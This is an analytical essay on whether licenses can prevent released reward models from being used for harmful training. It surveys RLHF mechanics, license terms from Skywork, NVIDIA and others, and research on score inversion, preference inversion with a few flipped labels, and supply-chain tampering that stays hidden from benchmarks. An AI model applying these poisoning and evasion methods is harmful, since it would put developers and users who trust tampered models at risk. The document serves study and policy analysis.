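# Can Licensing Stop Released Reward Models from Being Used for Harmful Training?

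## What reward models are and how licenses govern their release

A reward model is an AI model that gives an answer a numerical score. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the scores stand in for the judgments of people who compared answers by hand.

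Some companies and research groups publish the weights of their reward models, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, copy and alter the model. They can also train a policy to behave harmfully by reversing the reward model's scores or retraining it to score differently. Published models usually come with a license, and some licenses forbid harmful uses. Whether such a clause can stop anyone depends partly on the law and partly on how reward models work.

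### From comparisons to a score

To create the training data, a person or another AI system compares two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a reward model is usually built. The developer adds a small layer to an existing language model, and this layer converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer A into a single number, the score r(A).

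The scores then have to fit the comparisons. Most reward models link the two through the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts that people would pick A over B about 82 percent of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

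For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer people chose. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. The procedure adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss across all pairs. Because the formula has no term for honesty or safety, which kind of answer ends up with the higher score depends only on the labels.

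### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the developer uses it to train the policy on a set of prompts. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This loop runs for thousands of batches or more. The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the finished policy is a separate file that works without the reward model.

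A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy optimized hard enough against it drifts toward outputs that score well even if people don't want them. The symptoms Lambert lists are repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's distance from its starting model, and a setting called β controls the penalty's strength.

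The best possible policy under this penalty has a known form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(score / β) ÷ Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives only the two answers from before, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and picks each half the time. The new policy would choose A 57 percent of the time with β at 5, and 95 percent of the time with β at 0.5. The penalty keeps text fluent because the formula multiplies by the starting probability, so gibberish that the starting model almost never produces stays rare unless the reward model scores it extremely well. The penalty does not limit which answers the scores can favor. The formula holds for any scores, including reversed ones, and the person who runs the training picks β.

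Reward models also have uses outside this loop. In best-of-N sampling, a policy generates several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Developers also use reward models to score large collections of text and discard the lowest-scoring text before they train on the rest.

How well a borrowed reward model works depends on which of these jobs it does. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling. A model's benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The paper also used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B. Reward models from a different lineage often failed to improve the policy, even when their benchmark scores were high. Those built on Meta's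 Llama Instruct also did badly, although Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model. The paper recommends that developers copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than simply reuse its weights.

This is an obstacle to misuse, but probably a modest one, because someone who has downloaded a reward model can choose a policy to suit it. The lineage problem also did not disrupt the best-of-16 results.

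### Why developers publish reward models

Good comparisons are expensive to collect, and a published reward model spares others much of that work. In June 2024, the chip maker NVIDIA released a very large reward model "to support the ongoing development of LLMs [large language models] in the community," according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). NVIDIA had already used the model to filter and rank machine-generated data, which made up over 98 percent of the data that trained its own chatbot to follow instructions and preferences. The whole process needed only about 20,000 human-annotated examples.

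NVIDIA trained its model to rate each answer directly, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than using the Bradley–Terry design. A user can combine the five ratings into one score by a weighted sum and then use the model like any other reward model. NVIDIA's download page, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, lists synthetic data generation, reinforcement learning and the judging of answers among its intended uses. In the technical report, NVIDIA adds that it does not intend the model for generating toxic or harmful content, but whether users have a duty to comply depends on the license.

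The second example is much smaller and easier to use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights each from the company Skywork AI. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, largely from public collections. People checked a small share under a strict protocol, and language models and earlier reward models sorted the rest. The team then trained the models on the remaining 26 million pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The best of the eight leads the benchmark ranking that Malik and colleagues published. It picked the right answer out of four on 96.7 percent of the benchmark's safety questions.

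Liu and colleagues wanted to restart progress on open reward models, which they thought had stagnated. They found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the older standard benchmark, either derived from the same base model or had very similar training data. This overlap also shows how heavily developers build on each other's releases, so a license that binds later versions could in principle apply to a long line of successors.

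Published data can also be reused. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a new type of reward model on an earlier set of Skywork's preference pairs. The model adapts to different preferences when the user supplies a few example comparisons. Benchmarks depend on openness too. Liu and colleagues could compare 31 open reward models because outsiders could run them all, and they found that gains on RewardBench often failed to carry over to newer tests.

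### What a download makes permanent

A company that offers a model only as an online service keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests and close accounts. A developer has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. It can take down the download page, but existing copies still run, even offline, and their holders can alter them or pass them on. Responsible AI Licenses, a volunteer initiative that promotes licenses with limits on use, concedes that releasing code or data can mean giving up control over how people apply it.

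The number of copies of a released model grows quickly. The Hugging Face page for LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, a fairly ordinary open reward model, showed 62,006 downloads in one month. This is the number of downloads, not people, but it gives an idea of how soon recalling a model becomes hopeless.

Large size slows the spread of some reward models. The NVIDIA model is a 635-gigabyte download, and NVIDIA specifies sixteen data-center processors to run it. The smallest Skywork model has 0.6 billion weights and takes up little more than a gigabyte in the usual format. On the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, it averaged 70.9, nearly matching the 71.2 of Skywork's previous-generation model, which has 27 billion weights. Hardware requirements therefore offer less and less protection. After release, the developer's remaining control over a copy is mostly legal and comes from the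 license.

### Three kinds of license

A license is the text in which an owner sets out what others may do with a work. Three families matter for reward models.

Permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow nearly any use if the user keeps the notices. Neither of these two restricts what a model is used for. Permissive terms are the most common on published models. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted 174,163 model repositories with a license on Hugging Face in January 2024, and found that 38.1 percent used Apache and 17.5 percent used MIT.

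Copyleft licenses add a duty to share. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* defines copyleft as a way to make a program free and to require that all modified and extended versions be free as well. Anyone who distributes the software or a work based on it must offer the source code on the same terms, which is meant to prevent a middleman from turning shared work into a closed product. Copyleft does not restrict what the software is used for, so it would not by itself forbid harmful training. It matters here because it shows whether a license can make strangers do something they would rather not do.

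Behavioral-use licenses prohibit specific uses, such as harassment or unlawful surveillance. The best-known are Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). If a RAIL license allows derivatives, which it defines as works based on the licensed model in whatever ways it specifies, the same restrictions must apply to every later recipient. McDuff and colleagues, who favor such licenses, found RAIL terms on 1 percent of licensed repositories in September 2022 and 24 percent in January 2024. Much of that growth came from image generators that followed Stable Diffusion's example, and RAIL ranked only fourth by number of downloads. The counts cover all kinds of models, so they do not show how often reward models carry such terms.

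A licensor can try to enforce any of these licenses through copyright, contract, or both. Copyright gives the owner of a protected work a claim against anyone who copies or adapts it without permission, including people who never agreed to the license. A contract binds only the people who entered into it, and if one side breaches it, the other can usually recover compensation for its loss.

### Four links between a clause and its effect

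Suppose a developer releases a reward model under a license that forbids using it for harassment. Someone downloads it, uses its scores to train a policy that harasses people, and releases that policy online under a pseudonym. The license can stop this only if four conditions all hold.

1. The wording covers the act. The clause has to reach training with the scores, or the policy that comes out of it, and that policy need not contain any of the reward model's weights.
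2. A court would enforce it. The developer needs a valid claim under copyright or contract, against this particular person, in a court with power over them.
3. Somebody detects the breach and traces it. The training took place on the stranger's own machines, so an investigator has to work back from the policy's behavior to the reward model, and from the pseudonym to a name.
4. The remedy matters to the person who broke the license. An order to stop or to pay damages weighs heavily on a company with customers and assets, and far less on someone who has neither or who lives out of reach.

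A license can also work without a lawsuit, because a company's lawyers may read the clause and tell the engineers to pick another model. They will do so mainly when they expect the four links to hold against their own company, so the people who comply most readily may be those least likely to train a harmful policy.

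## How a released reward model can be turned to harmful training

Anyone who holds a reward model's weights can turn it toward harm in up to three ways. Score inversion reverses the sign of the scores without changing the model. Preference inversion retrains the model on pairs that label the harmful answer "better", which produces an altered copy. A few recent reward models also read example comparisons along with each question, so a user can steer them toward harm by supplying bad examples. These methods differ in how precisely they target harm and in whether they change the weights, which will matter for whether a license covers them.

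### Score inversion in a toy case

Score inversion is the cheapest route, since the misuser only has to multiply each score by minus one before it enters the training loop. The policy then moves toward whatever the reward model rates worst. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives an idea of where that leads. With reversed scores it becomes

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(−score / β)

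where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model can give only three answers to a prompt: a sound one, a harmful one and gibberish. The table shows each answer's score and its probability before and after training.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Normal scores, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
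| Sound | 90% | 2 | 99.8% | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmful | 9.99% | −2 | 0.2% | 82.0% | 25.1% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | −6 | about 0% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

With reversed scores and β at 1, the sound answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e^(−2), or about 0.122. The harmful answer gets 0.0999 × e^2, about 0.738, and gibberish gets 0.0001 × e^6, about 0.040. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three, 0.900, gives the percentages in the table. The harmful answer's share is 82 percent, roughly what someone misusing the model would want.

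Halving β doubles every exponent, so gibberish now gets a multiplier of e^12, about 163,000. That more than makes up for its tiny starting probability, and gibberish ends up with three quarters of the total probability. In this example, tuning β can raise the harmful answer's probability to at most 84 percent, with β near 0.88. The probability falls if β is higher or lower.

Reversing a general quality score is a crude way to get a harmful policy. Dangerous advice scores low, but so do wrong answers, broken grammar and text in the wrong language. Training on the reversed score rewards all of these, with the highest reward going to the text that originally scored lowest.

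How crude reversed training is depends on the starting model and on which answers score lowest. If the starting model has had safety training and gives the harmful answer and gibberish only 0.01 percent of the time each, reversed training with β at 1 raises the harmful answer to 0.4 percent and gibberish to 23 percent. The formula can only multiply the starting model's probabilities, although a misuser can choose a starting model that gives harmful answers more often. With the original probabilities but the two low scores swapped, so that the harmful answer gets −6 and gibberish gets −2, the harmful answer takes more than 99 percent at both settings of β. A reversed reward model is thus most dangerous if harmful answers, rather than merely bad ones, get the lowest scores.

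### What real reward models score lowest

Some evidence comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten highly ranked open reward models, including earlier Skywork models and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold between roughly 128,000 and 256,000 entries, including words, word fragments and bits of computer code.

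Of two small reward models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanity and words for violence, while the one built on Llama 3.2 gave them mostly to stray fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness affected the Gemma-based model more and training for helpfulness affected the Llama-based one more. Reversing the Gemma-based model's scores would probably push a policy toward abusive language, and reversing the Llama-based model's scores would mostly produce nonsense.

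Even the Gemma-based model would be a poor measure of harm. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words appear so often in the training data's rejected answers. Most of the ten models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones on this question, whereas reversed training relies on the low scores. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, many words scored badly on both questions, so a low score for "best" does not imply a high score for "worst".

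One-word replies differ greatly from full answers, though the team reports similar asymmetries for longer strings. The result fits the toy case. What reversing a reward model produces depends on the particular model, and its developer may not know in advance which responses it scores lowest.

### An accidental reversal and a deliberate one

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. The people comparing the continuations were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

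According to the researchers, a policy trained on a reversed reward normally ends up writing nonsense. In this case the faulty code reversed the KL penalty as well, so training still held the policy close to natural language while driving it toward the content that people rated lowest. The paper does not explain the arithmetic, but the penalty is probably part of the combined reward. Reversing the whole sum would then have turned the penalty into a bonus for straying from normal text, and the extra flip would have turned it back into a penalty.

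The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output." They were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The penalty mattered a great deal here. When the team left it out in a related experiment and trained a policy on an ordinary, unreversed sentiment score, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The labeling instructions also mattered, because they put one specific kind of text at the bottom of the scale, which gave the reversed training a clear target.

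In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) describe a drug-design program deliberately set to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. The program proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours, including known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Nobody made or tested any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, rightly treats the result as proof of how easily someone can redirect such a program, not of how toxic the substances would be.

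A toxicity predictor differs from a reward model trained on human comparisons, but the case helps to explain when reversing a model's scores works well. The predictor measures one narrow property, so reversing its scores has a specific effect. An open reward model that judges only safety would presumably be easier to misuse in this way than one that judges answers in general.

### Preference inversion

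Retraining a reward model gives someone misusing it more control than reversing its score, because they can choose which answers score highly and still keep gibberish at the bottom. Puri and Prakash (2026) report the most direct test so far in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, which used two of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, each with 8 billion weights. One is derived from Llama 3.1 and the other from Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

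The training data consisted of everyday questions in eight areas, including medicine, personal finance, law, sports and home repair. Each question came with a sound answer and one that seemed reasonable but would hurt a person who followed it. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a toddler's first seizure during a fever. Both answers identify the likely cause, but the sound one advises taking the child to a doctor that day, while the harmful one says a hospital visit is usually unnecessary.

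Puri and Prakash retrained the reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single area, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair labeled as the better one. They tested the retrained models on 799 new pairs from all eight areas. A different language model had written the test pairs, so a reward model could not do well merely by recognizing the style of the training pairs.

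Before retraining, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer above the sound one. It did so in 87.6 percent of the test pairs after retraining on medical questions and in 97.6 percent after retraining on financial ones (another table in the paper gives 95.5 percent). The change extended well beyond the training topic. The medical version scored the harmful answer higher in all of the home-safety pairs, 97 percent of the legal pairs, and 55 percent of the relationship-advice pairs, its lowest rate. The Qwen-based model scored the harmful answer higher in 91.5 percent of the test pairs after medical training and 95.7 percent after financial training.

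Any narrow retraining might make a reward model unreliable, so the researchers also ran a benign control. They retrained the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and labeled the politer one as better. This version preferred the harmful answer in 9.5 percent of the test pairs. Puri and Prakash offer a plausible reason. The politer answers in training also tended to be vaguer, and the harmful answers in the test were more reassuring, so a model that had learned to favor soothing answers would sometimes choose the harmful one. The harmful labels still account for most of the effect, since the rate with them was 87.6 percent.

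#### How 1,000 pairs could be enough

The paper also examines what changed inside the models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and scores the answer by the angle between that arrow and a fixed reference arrow. A smaller angle gives a higher score, and any angle below 90 degrees gives a positive score. In the original Llama-based model, the angle averaged 77.9 degrees for sound answers and 92.8 degrees for harmful ones, a gap of about 15 degrees.

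Retraining shrank this gap drastically, even in the politeness control, where only about 1.2 degrees remained. Harmful labels also turned the arrows slightly, which did not happen in the control, so that harmful answers ended up 1 to 1.4 degrees closer to the reference than sound ones. After 10 of the 63 training steps, most of the gap had gone, but the model still preferred sound answers. Once the gap is so small, a slight turn is enough to reverse the order. That may be why so few examples sufficed, although Puri and Prakash have not shown that the gap must shrink before the preference can flip.

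Retraining also narrowed the gap between the answers' scores. The original models scored the sound answer 37 points above the harmful one on average, while the retrained models scored the harmful answer about 3 points higher. The smaller gap offers little protection by itself, because the policy formula divides the score by β, and someone misusing the model can choose a smaller β to magnify the gap. A smaller β would also magnify the reward model's mistakes.

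#### What a benchmark would show

The change barely lowered scores on RewardBench 2. The original Llama-based model scored 83.8 percent, the financial version 79.0 and the medical version 78.5. Both altered models still beat the unaltered Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. Even on the benchmark's safety questions, the score fell only from 96.3 percent to 89.8 for the financial version and 85.3 for the medical one.

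Someone who compared an altered copy with the original's published results would notice that its scores had dropped. But a developer who found the same copy under a new name would see a good reward model with a good safety score.

Puri and Prakash think that the models learned something narrower than a preference for harm in general. The training pairs all involved one kind of harm, plausible but bad advice, while the benchmark also tests other kinds. Another of their tests supports this. They built pairs of answers to eight broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The medical version preferred the harmful answer in only 17 percent of pairs, the financial version in 37 percent, and the politeness control in close to zero.

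The study tested only two reward models, both from one company, almost every result rests on a single training run, and language models wrote all of the questions and answers. Its main limit is that Puri and Prakash measured how reward models score pairs of answers and did not train any policy on the altered scores. They worry most about a supply-chain attack, in which a developer downloads a tampered reward model and unknowingly trains a policy with it, but they call this risk "inferred rather than demonstrated."

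### From altered scores to an altered policy

A small experiment by Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, fills part of that gap. In their hypothetical scenario, a customer wants to train a policy that produces less hate speech, but the training platform secretly swaps the "better" and "worse" labels on comparisons that involve hate speech.

The researchers took 6,192 comparisons from a public dataset. About a quarter of the comparisons involved hate speech, and the researchers flipped between 25 and 100 percent of those labels. They trained reward models on the altered data and used them to train GPT-2 models of three sizes. They then used a reward model trained on clean data to score the GPT-2 models' outputs.

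Policies trained on corrupted scores generally wrote text that the clean model rated lower, especially when the researchers had flipped every hate-speech label. But the pattern was uneven, and the largest policy's text got worse in general, with scores that moved toward zero. This resembles the toy case, where some of the training goes into producing bad text of no particular kind.

The tampering was again hard to spot from overall accuracy. With every targeted label flipped, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 59.1 percent for one type of reward model and only from 66.7 to 63.4 percent for the other.

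This is modest evidence because all of the models had fewer than 1 billion weights and a reward model, not people, judged the outputs. Entezami and Naseh also trained their own reward models rather than altering a released one. The experiment does support the expectation that a policy picks up its reward model's preferences, including bad ones. Neither they nor Puri and Prakash trained a modern policy on an inverted copy of a released reward model, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

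### Steering by example

Hong and colleagues tested how much examples alone can change their steerable reward model's judgments. They reversed the labels on examples from two collections of safety and helpfulness comparisons, so that the examples favored harmful or dishonest answers. They then checked whether the model would apply the reversed standard to new pairs of answers.

It did so more reliably as the number of examples rose from 1 toward 64, and chose the answer that the reversed standard favored up to 89 percent of the time. The conventional reward models in the comparison could not adapt this way.

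The user can also control how large the shift is. In a test with moral dilemmas, the researchers flipped the preference in anywhere from none to all of the examples, and the model followed the flipped preference in a similar share of new cases. On average, the two shares differed by about 10 percentage points with 8 examples and 8 points with 64.

This flexibility is the purpose of Hong and colleagues' design, and it has many legitimate uses because people disagree about what makes a good answer. But it also removes most of the work of preference inversion. Someone misusing the reward model does not have to train anything or make an altered copy of it, and the harmful standard exists only in the examples.

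The scores can also be used to train a policy. Hong and colleagues used them to train a small model on mathematics, and it solved 53.8 percent of a standard set of problems, compared with 51.4 percent for a model trained with a conventional reward model. They did not train a policy on the reversed safety examples, so that step is untested here too.

### What a released reward model adds for a misuser

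Someone who wants scores for harmful training can get them without a released reward model. The simplest way is to instruct an ordinary open language model to grade answers and give bad ones high marks. If that works about as well as using a reward model, even a perfectly enforced license on reward models would prevent little harmful training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the basic method works. They wrote instructions for two graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones, and used the graders to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on questions about code, health, law or car maintenance. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more broadly misaligned, and began to express malicious intent or promote illegal acts in reply to unrelated questions. The effect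 was much stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. That fits the toy case, in which training could barely reinforce a harmful answer that the starting model almost never gave.

Others have repeated this with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Puri and Prakash cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues, who trained open-weight policies with an instructed language model as the grader. This caused stronger misalignment than supervised training on the same number of samples, in which a policy imitates example answers, but only after the researchers overcame a difficulty in getting the training started.

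An instructed grader can also be nearly as accurate as a specialized reward model. Hong and colleagues compared the two on RM-Bench, another test for reward models. They asked an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to judge the answers, and it scored 70.3 percent. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2 percent. The reward model did better on safety questions, scoring 96.0 percent against 90.9 percent, so the instructed grader is slightly worse at recognizing harm.

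Someone who still wants a reward model can build one. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to teach GPT-2 a style of writing. Large public collections of comparisons now exist, and anyone can flip their labels.

A misuser could also skip scores and train the policy directly on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment this way with 6,000 examples per topic. Puri and Prakash, who used 1,000, got a much weaker result, with between 1.2 and 8 percent of answers to broad questions misaligned. Scores do seem to have an advantage over direct imitation. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that training with a moderation reward model made policies more likely to answer harmful requests than supervised training did.

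A released reward model mainly makes harmful training easier and cheaper. Training can require a great many scores; Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled answers to train a single policy. A small reward model processes an answer once and returns a number, while a general-purpose grader is often larger and may write out its reasoning first. These savings could matter to someone with little money or skill, but a determined group would probably go ahead without them.

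License restrictions on reward models alone would therefore not cover the easiest substitute, a general-purpose model used as a grader. Many general-purpose models carry permissive licenses, so a misuser could use one this way without breaking any clause about harmful use.

The argument is much weaker against a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker wants other people to download and trust a tampered reward model. A grader on the attacker's own computer does not help with that. A strong released model is useful to such an attacker because it keeps its good benchmark scores after tampering.

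It is unclear whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory. The reversal at OpenAI was a bug, and the one in drug discovery was a demonstration. Puri and Prakash warn of tampered reward models but cite no real incident. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance because anyone misusing a reward model can train in private.

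## What the licenses on released reward models allow and forbid

Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a general-purpose language model, so some of its license terms may come from the base model's owner. Meta and Google, for example, attached lists of forbidden uses to several generations of their open models and required anyone who shared an altered version to pass the restrictions on. A reward model may therefore carry a ban on harmful uses that its developers did not write, or no ban at all because they started from a different base model.

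The license on a Skywork-Reward-V2 model depends on which model it was built on. In the model card, the description that accompanies a download, Liu and colleagues place the four models built on Llama under Meta's community licenses for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which come with an acceptable use policy. The four built on Qwen3 are under Apache 2.0, which has no such policy.

Someone who wants to misuse a reward model loses little by choosing a Qwen-based one. The largest Qwen-based model averages 79.3 on the seven benchmarks the team used, compared with 85.8 for the Llama-based model of the same size and training data. Puri and Prakash inverted both models with similar success.

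### Eleven releases and their terms

Skywork released an earlier generation of reward models in 2024 under its own Skywork Community License, which allows commercial use without a separate application. On the models' card, Skywork declares that nobody should use them for unlawful actions or for activities that threaten national or societal security, and asks users not to deploy them in internet services without security reviews and records. This declaration is separate from the card's license section and ends with the hope that all users will comply. It would be a weak basis for a legal claim unless the license itself repeated it.

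Restrictions can also go unmentioned when one developer builds on another's model. Skywork built the larger of these two models on Google's Gemma 2. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) requires anyone who distributes an altered Gemma model to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own license and to tell recipients about them. Skywork's card mentions neither Google's restrictions nor Meta's, so a user who relies on it would not learn about either.

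A reward model's training data can also bring in license terms. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2* (2025) covers one of the reward models the institute trained for RewardBench 2. It lists Meta's Llama 3.1 license, and adds Google's Gemma terms and Alibaba's Qwen license because other companies' models generated some of the training data.

NVIDIA has licensed its reward models in several ways. *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* (2024), the page for a model built on Llama, requires users to accept Meta's license and acceptable use policy. In June 2025, NVIDIA put a Qwen-based reward model under its own license alone. In October 2025, it did the same with a model that grades answers against a principle the user writes, and it put a model similar to the 2024 one under both its own license and Meta's. NVIDIA then dropped these terms for newer reward models. *Qwen3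 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) lists Apache 2.0, and the reward model that NVIDIA released in June 2026 uses OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license written for AI models.

| Reward model | Developer and date | License | Limits on use | Terms from a base model or training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (8B and 27B) | Skywork, 2024 | Skywork Community License | Declaration against unlawful use and security threats | None named on the card |
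| Skywork-Reward-V2, four Llama-based models | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 or 3.2 license | Meta's acceptable use policy | The whole license |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, four Qwen-based models | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None | The whole license |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | Llama 3.1 license | Meta's acceptable use policy | Llama license; Gemma and Qwen terms through the data |
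| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | NVIDIA, June 2024 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Unlawful uses or guardrail clause, depending on the version | None named |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA, 2024 | Llama 3.1 license | Meta's acceptable use policy | The whole license |
| Qwen-3-Nemotron-32B-Reward | NVIDIA, June 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Guardrail clause and ethics terms | None named |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | NVIDIA, October 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Guardrail clause and ethics terms | None named |
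| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle | NVIDIA, October 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Guardrail clause and ethics terms | Llama 3.3 license |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 | NVIDIA, March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None | None named |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-GenRM | NVIDIA, June 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | None named |

Developers sometimes add advice that is easy to mistake for a restriction. Liu and colleagues recommend their highest-scoring model only for research because they trained it on the complete data set, with about a third of the pairs flipped, but this recommendation is not a term of the license.

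### NVIDIA's terms from 2024 to 2026

The Open Model License that NVIDIA issued on June 14, 2024 prohibited using its products for any purpose that violates the law. It listed as examples illegal surveillance, illegal collection of biometric data, illegal harassment, abuse, threats or bullying, and intentionally misleading or deceiving others. NVIDIA only "encourages" users to act on wider ethical matters, such as reducing bias and harm to vulnerable groups.

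A ban on unlawful use covers much less than a ban on harmful use. Someone who trains a policy at home to give plausible but dangerous medical advice may not have broken any law yet. The clause would apply once they used the policy to defraud or harass people, but by then the police would have stronger grounds to act than NVIDIA.

By April 28, 2025, NVIDIA had replaced the list of unlawful uses with a reference to its Trustworthy AI terms, a separate document, and added a guardrail clause. Under this clause, a user's rights ended automatically if they bypassed, disabled or weakened any safety guardrail or technical limitation in the model. The clause also covered encryption, security, digital rights management and authentication. It had no exception for accidents, research, or users who put their own safeguard in place.

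This wording was very broad for a model that people download to alter. Ordinary retraining can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behavior, as Puri and Prakash's politeness control did with a Skywork reward model. If a reward model's preference for safe answers counts as a guardrail, the same harmless retraining of an NVIDIA model could have ended the user's license without anyone noticing.

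On October 24, 2025, NVIDIA softened the clause so that a user lost the license only if they disabled a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case." A company could then replace NVIDIA's filter with a similar one of its own.

The October text also introduced the category "Special-Purpose Model" for models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks and that people should not use for anything else. A reward model would fit this description well, but the category has little legal effect. NVIDIA may apply the label in a model's documentation. Users are then responsible for reading about the limitations, but ignoring them doesn't end the license.

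Less than two months later, NVIDIA removed nearly all of these limits for its main family of language models, Nemotron. The Nemotron Open Model License, dated December 15, 2025, has no guardrail clause, no list of forbidden uses and no reference to the Trustworthy AI terms. The grant is also irrevocable, whereas the earlier licenses could be revoked on stated grounds. The license now terminates only if the user files a lawsuit alleging that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. On April 2, 2026, NVIDIA released an Open Model Agreement that has almost identical wording but is not specific to Nemotron.

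Both texts still require users to obey export controls and sanctions, which restrict some end uses as well as destinations and recipients. That requirement could matter if someone used a model for a weapons program, but it does not obviously apply to a policy trained to harass people or give bad financial advice.

In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that maintains the OpenMDW-1.1 license, announced that NVIDIA would use it for future Nemotron releases. This license is more permissive still. It lets people deal in the model "without restriction" if they keep the license text and notices when they distribute it, and it places no obligations on the model's outputs. As with the two preceding NVIDIA licenses, users who sue over infringement lose their rights under the license.

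NVIDIA restates the old clause as a recommendation on the model card for its June 2026 reward model. It repeats much of the October 2025 wording, writing that "we advise against circumvention" of safety guardrails without a similar substitute. Users who ignore this advice keep their license.

The changes did not lift the restrictions on every older reward model. In August 2026, NVIDIA's page for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward still referred users to the Open Model License for restrictions on use, and the October 2025 text of that license was still online. The other NVIDIA reward models in the table under this license also predate the switch to permissive terms.

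It is less clear which version binds a particular user. Someone who downloaded the 340-billion-weight model in June 2024 accepted the list of unlawful uses, but someone who follows the link now presumably finds the guardrail clause. The 2024 license lets NVIDIA update its terms to comply with legal and regulatory requirements, and users must then accept the update or stop using the model. This power probably doesn't cover a new guardrail clause unless some law required one.

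### Whether the guardrail clause covers inversion

The guardrail clause comes closest to covering preference inversion, which removes the model's tendency to score harmful answers low. NVIDIA could argue that this tendency is a safety guardrail, or at least a technical limitation, and that the user disabled it without providing a substitute.

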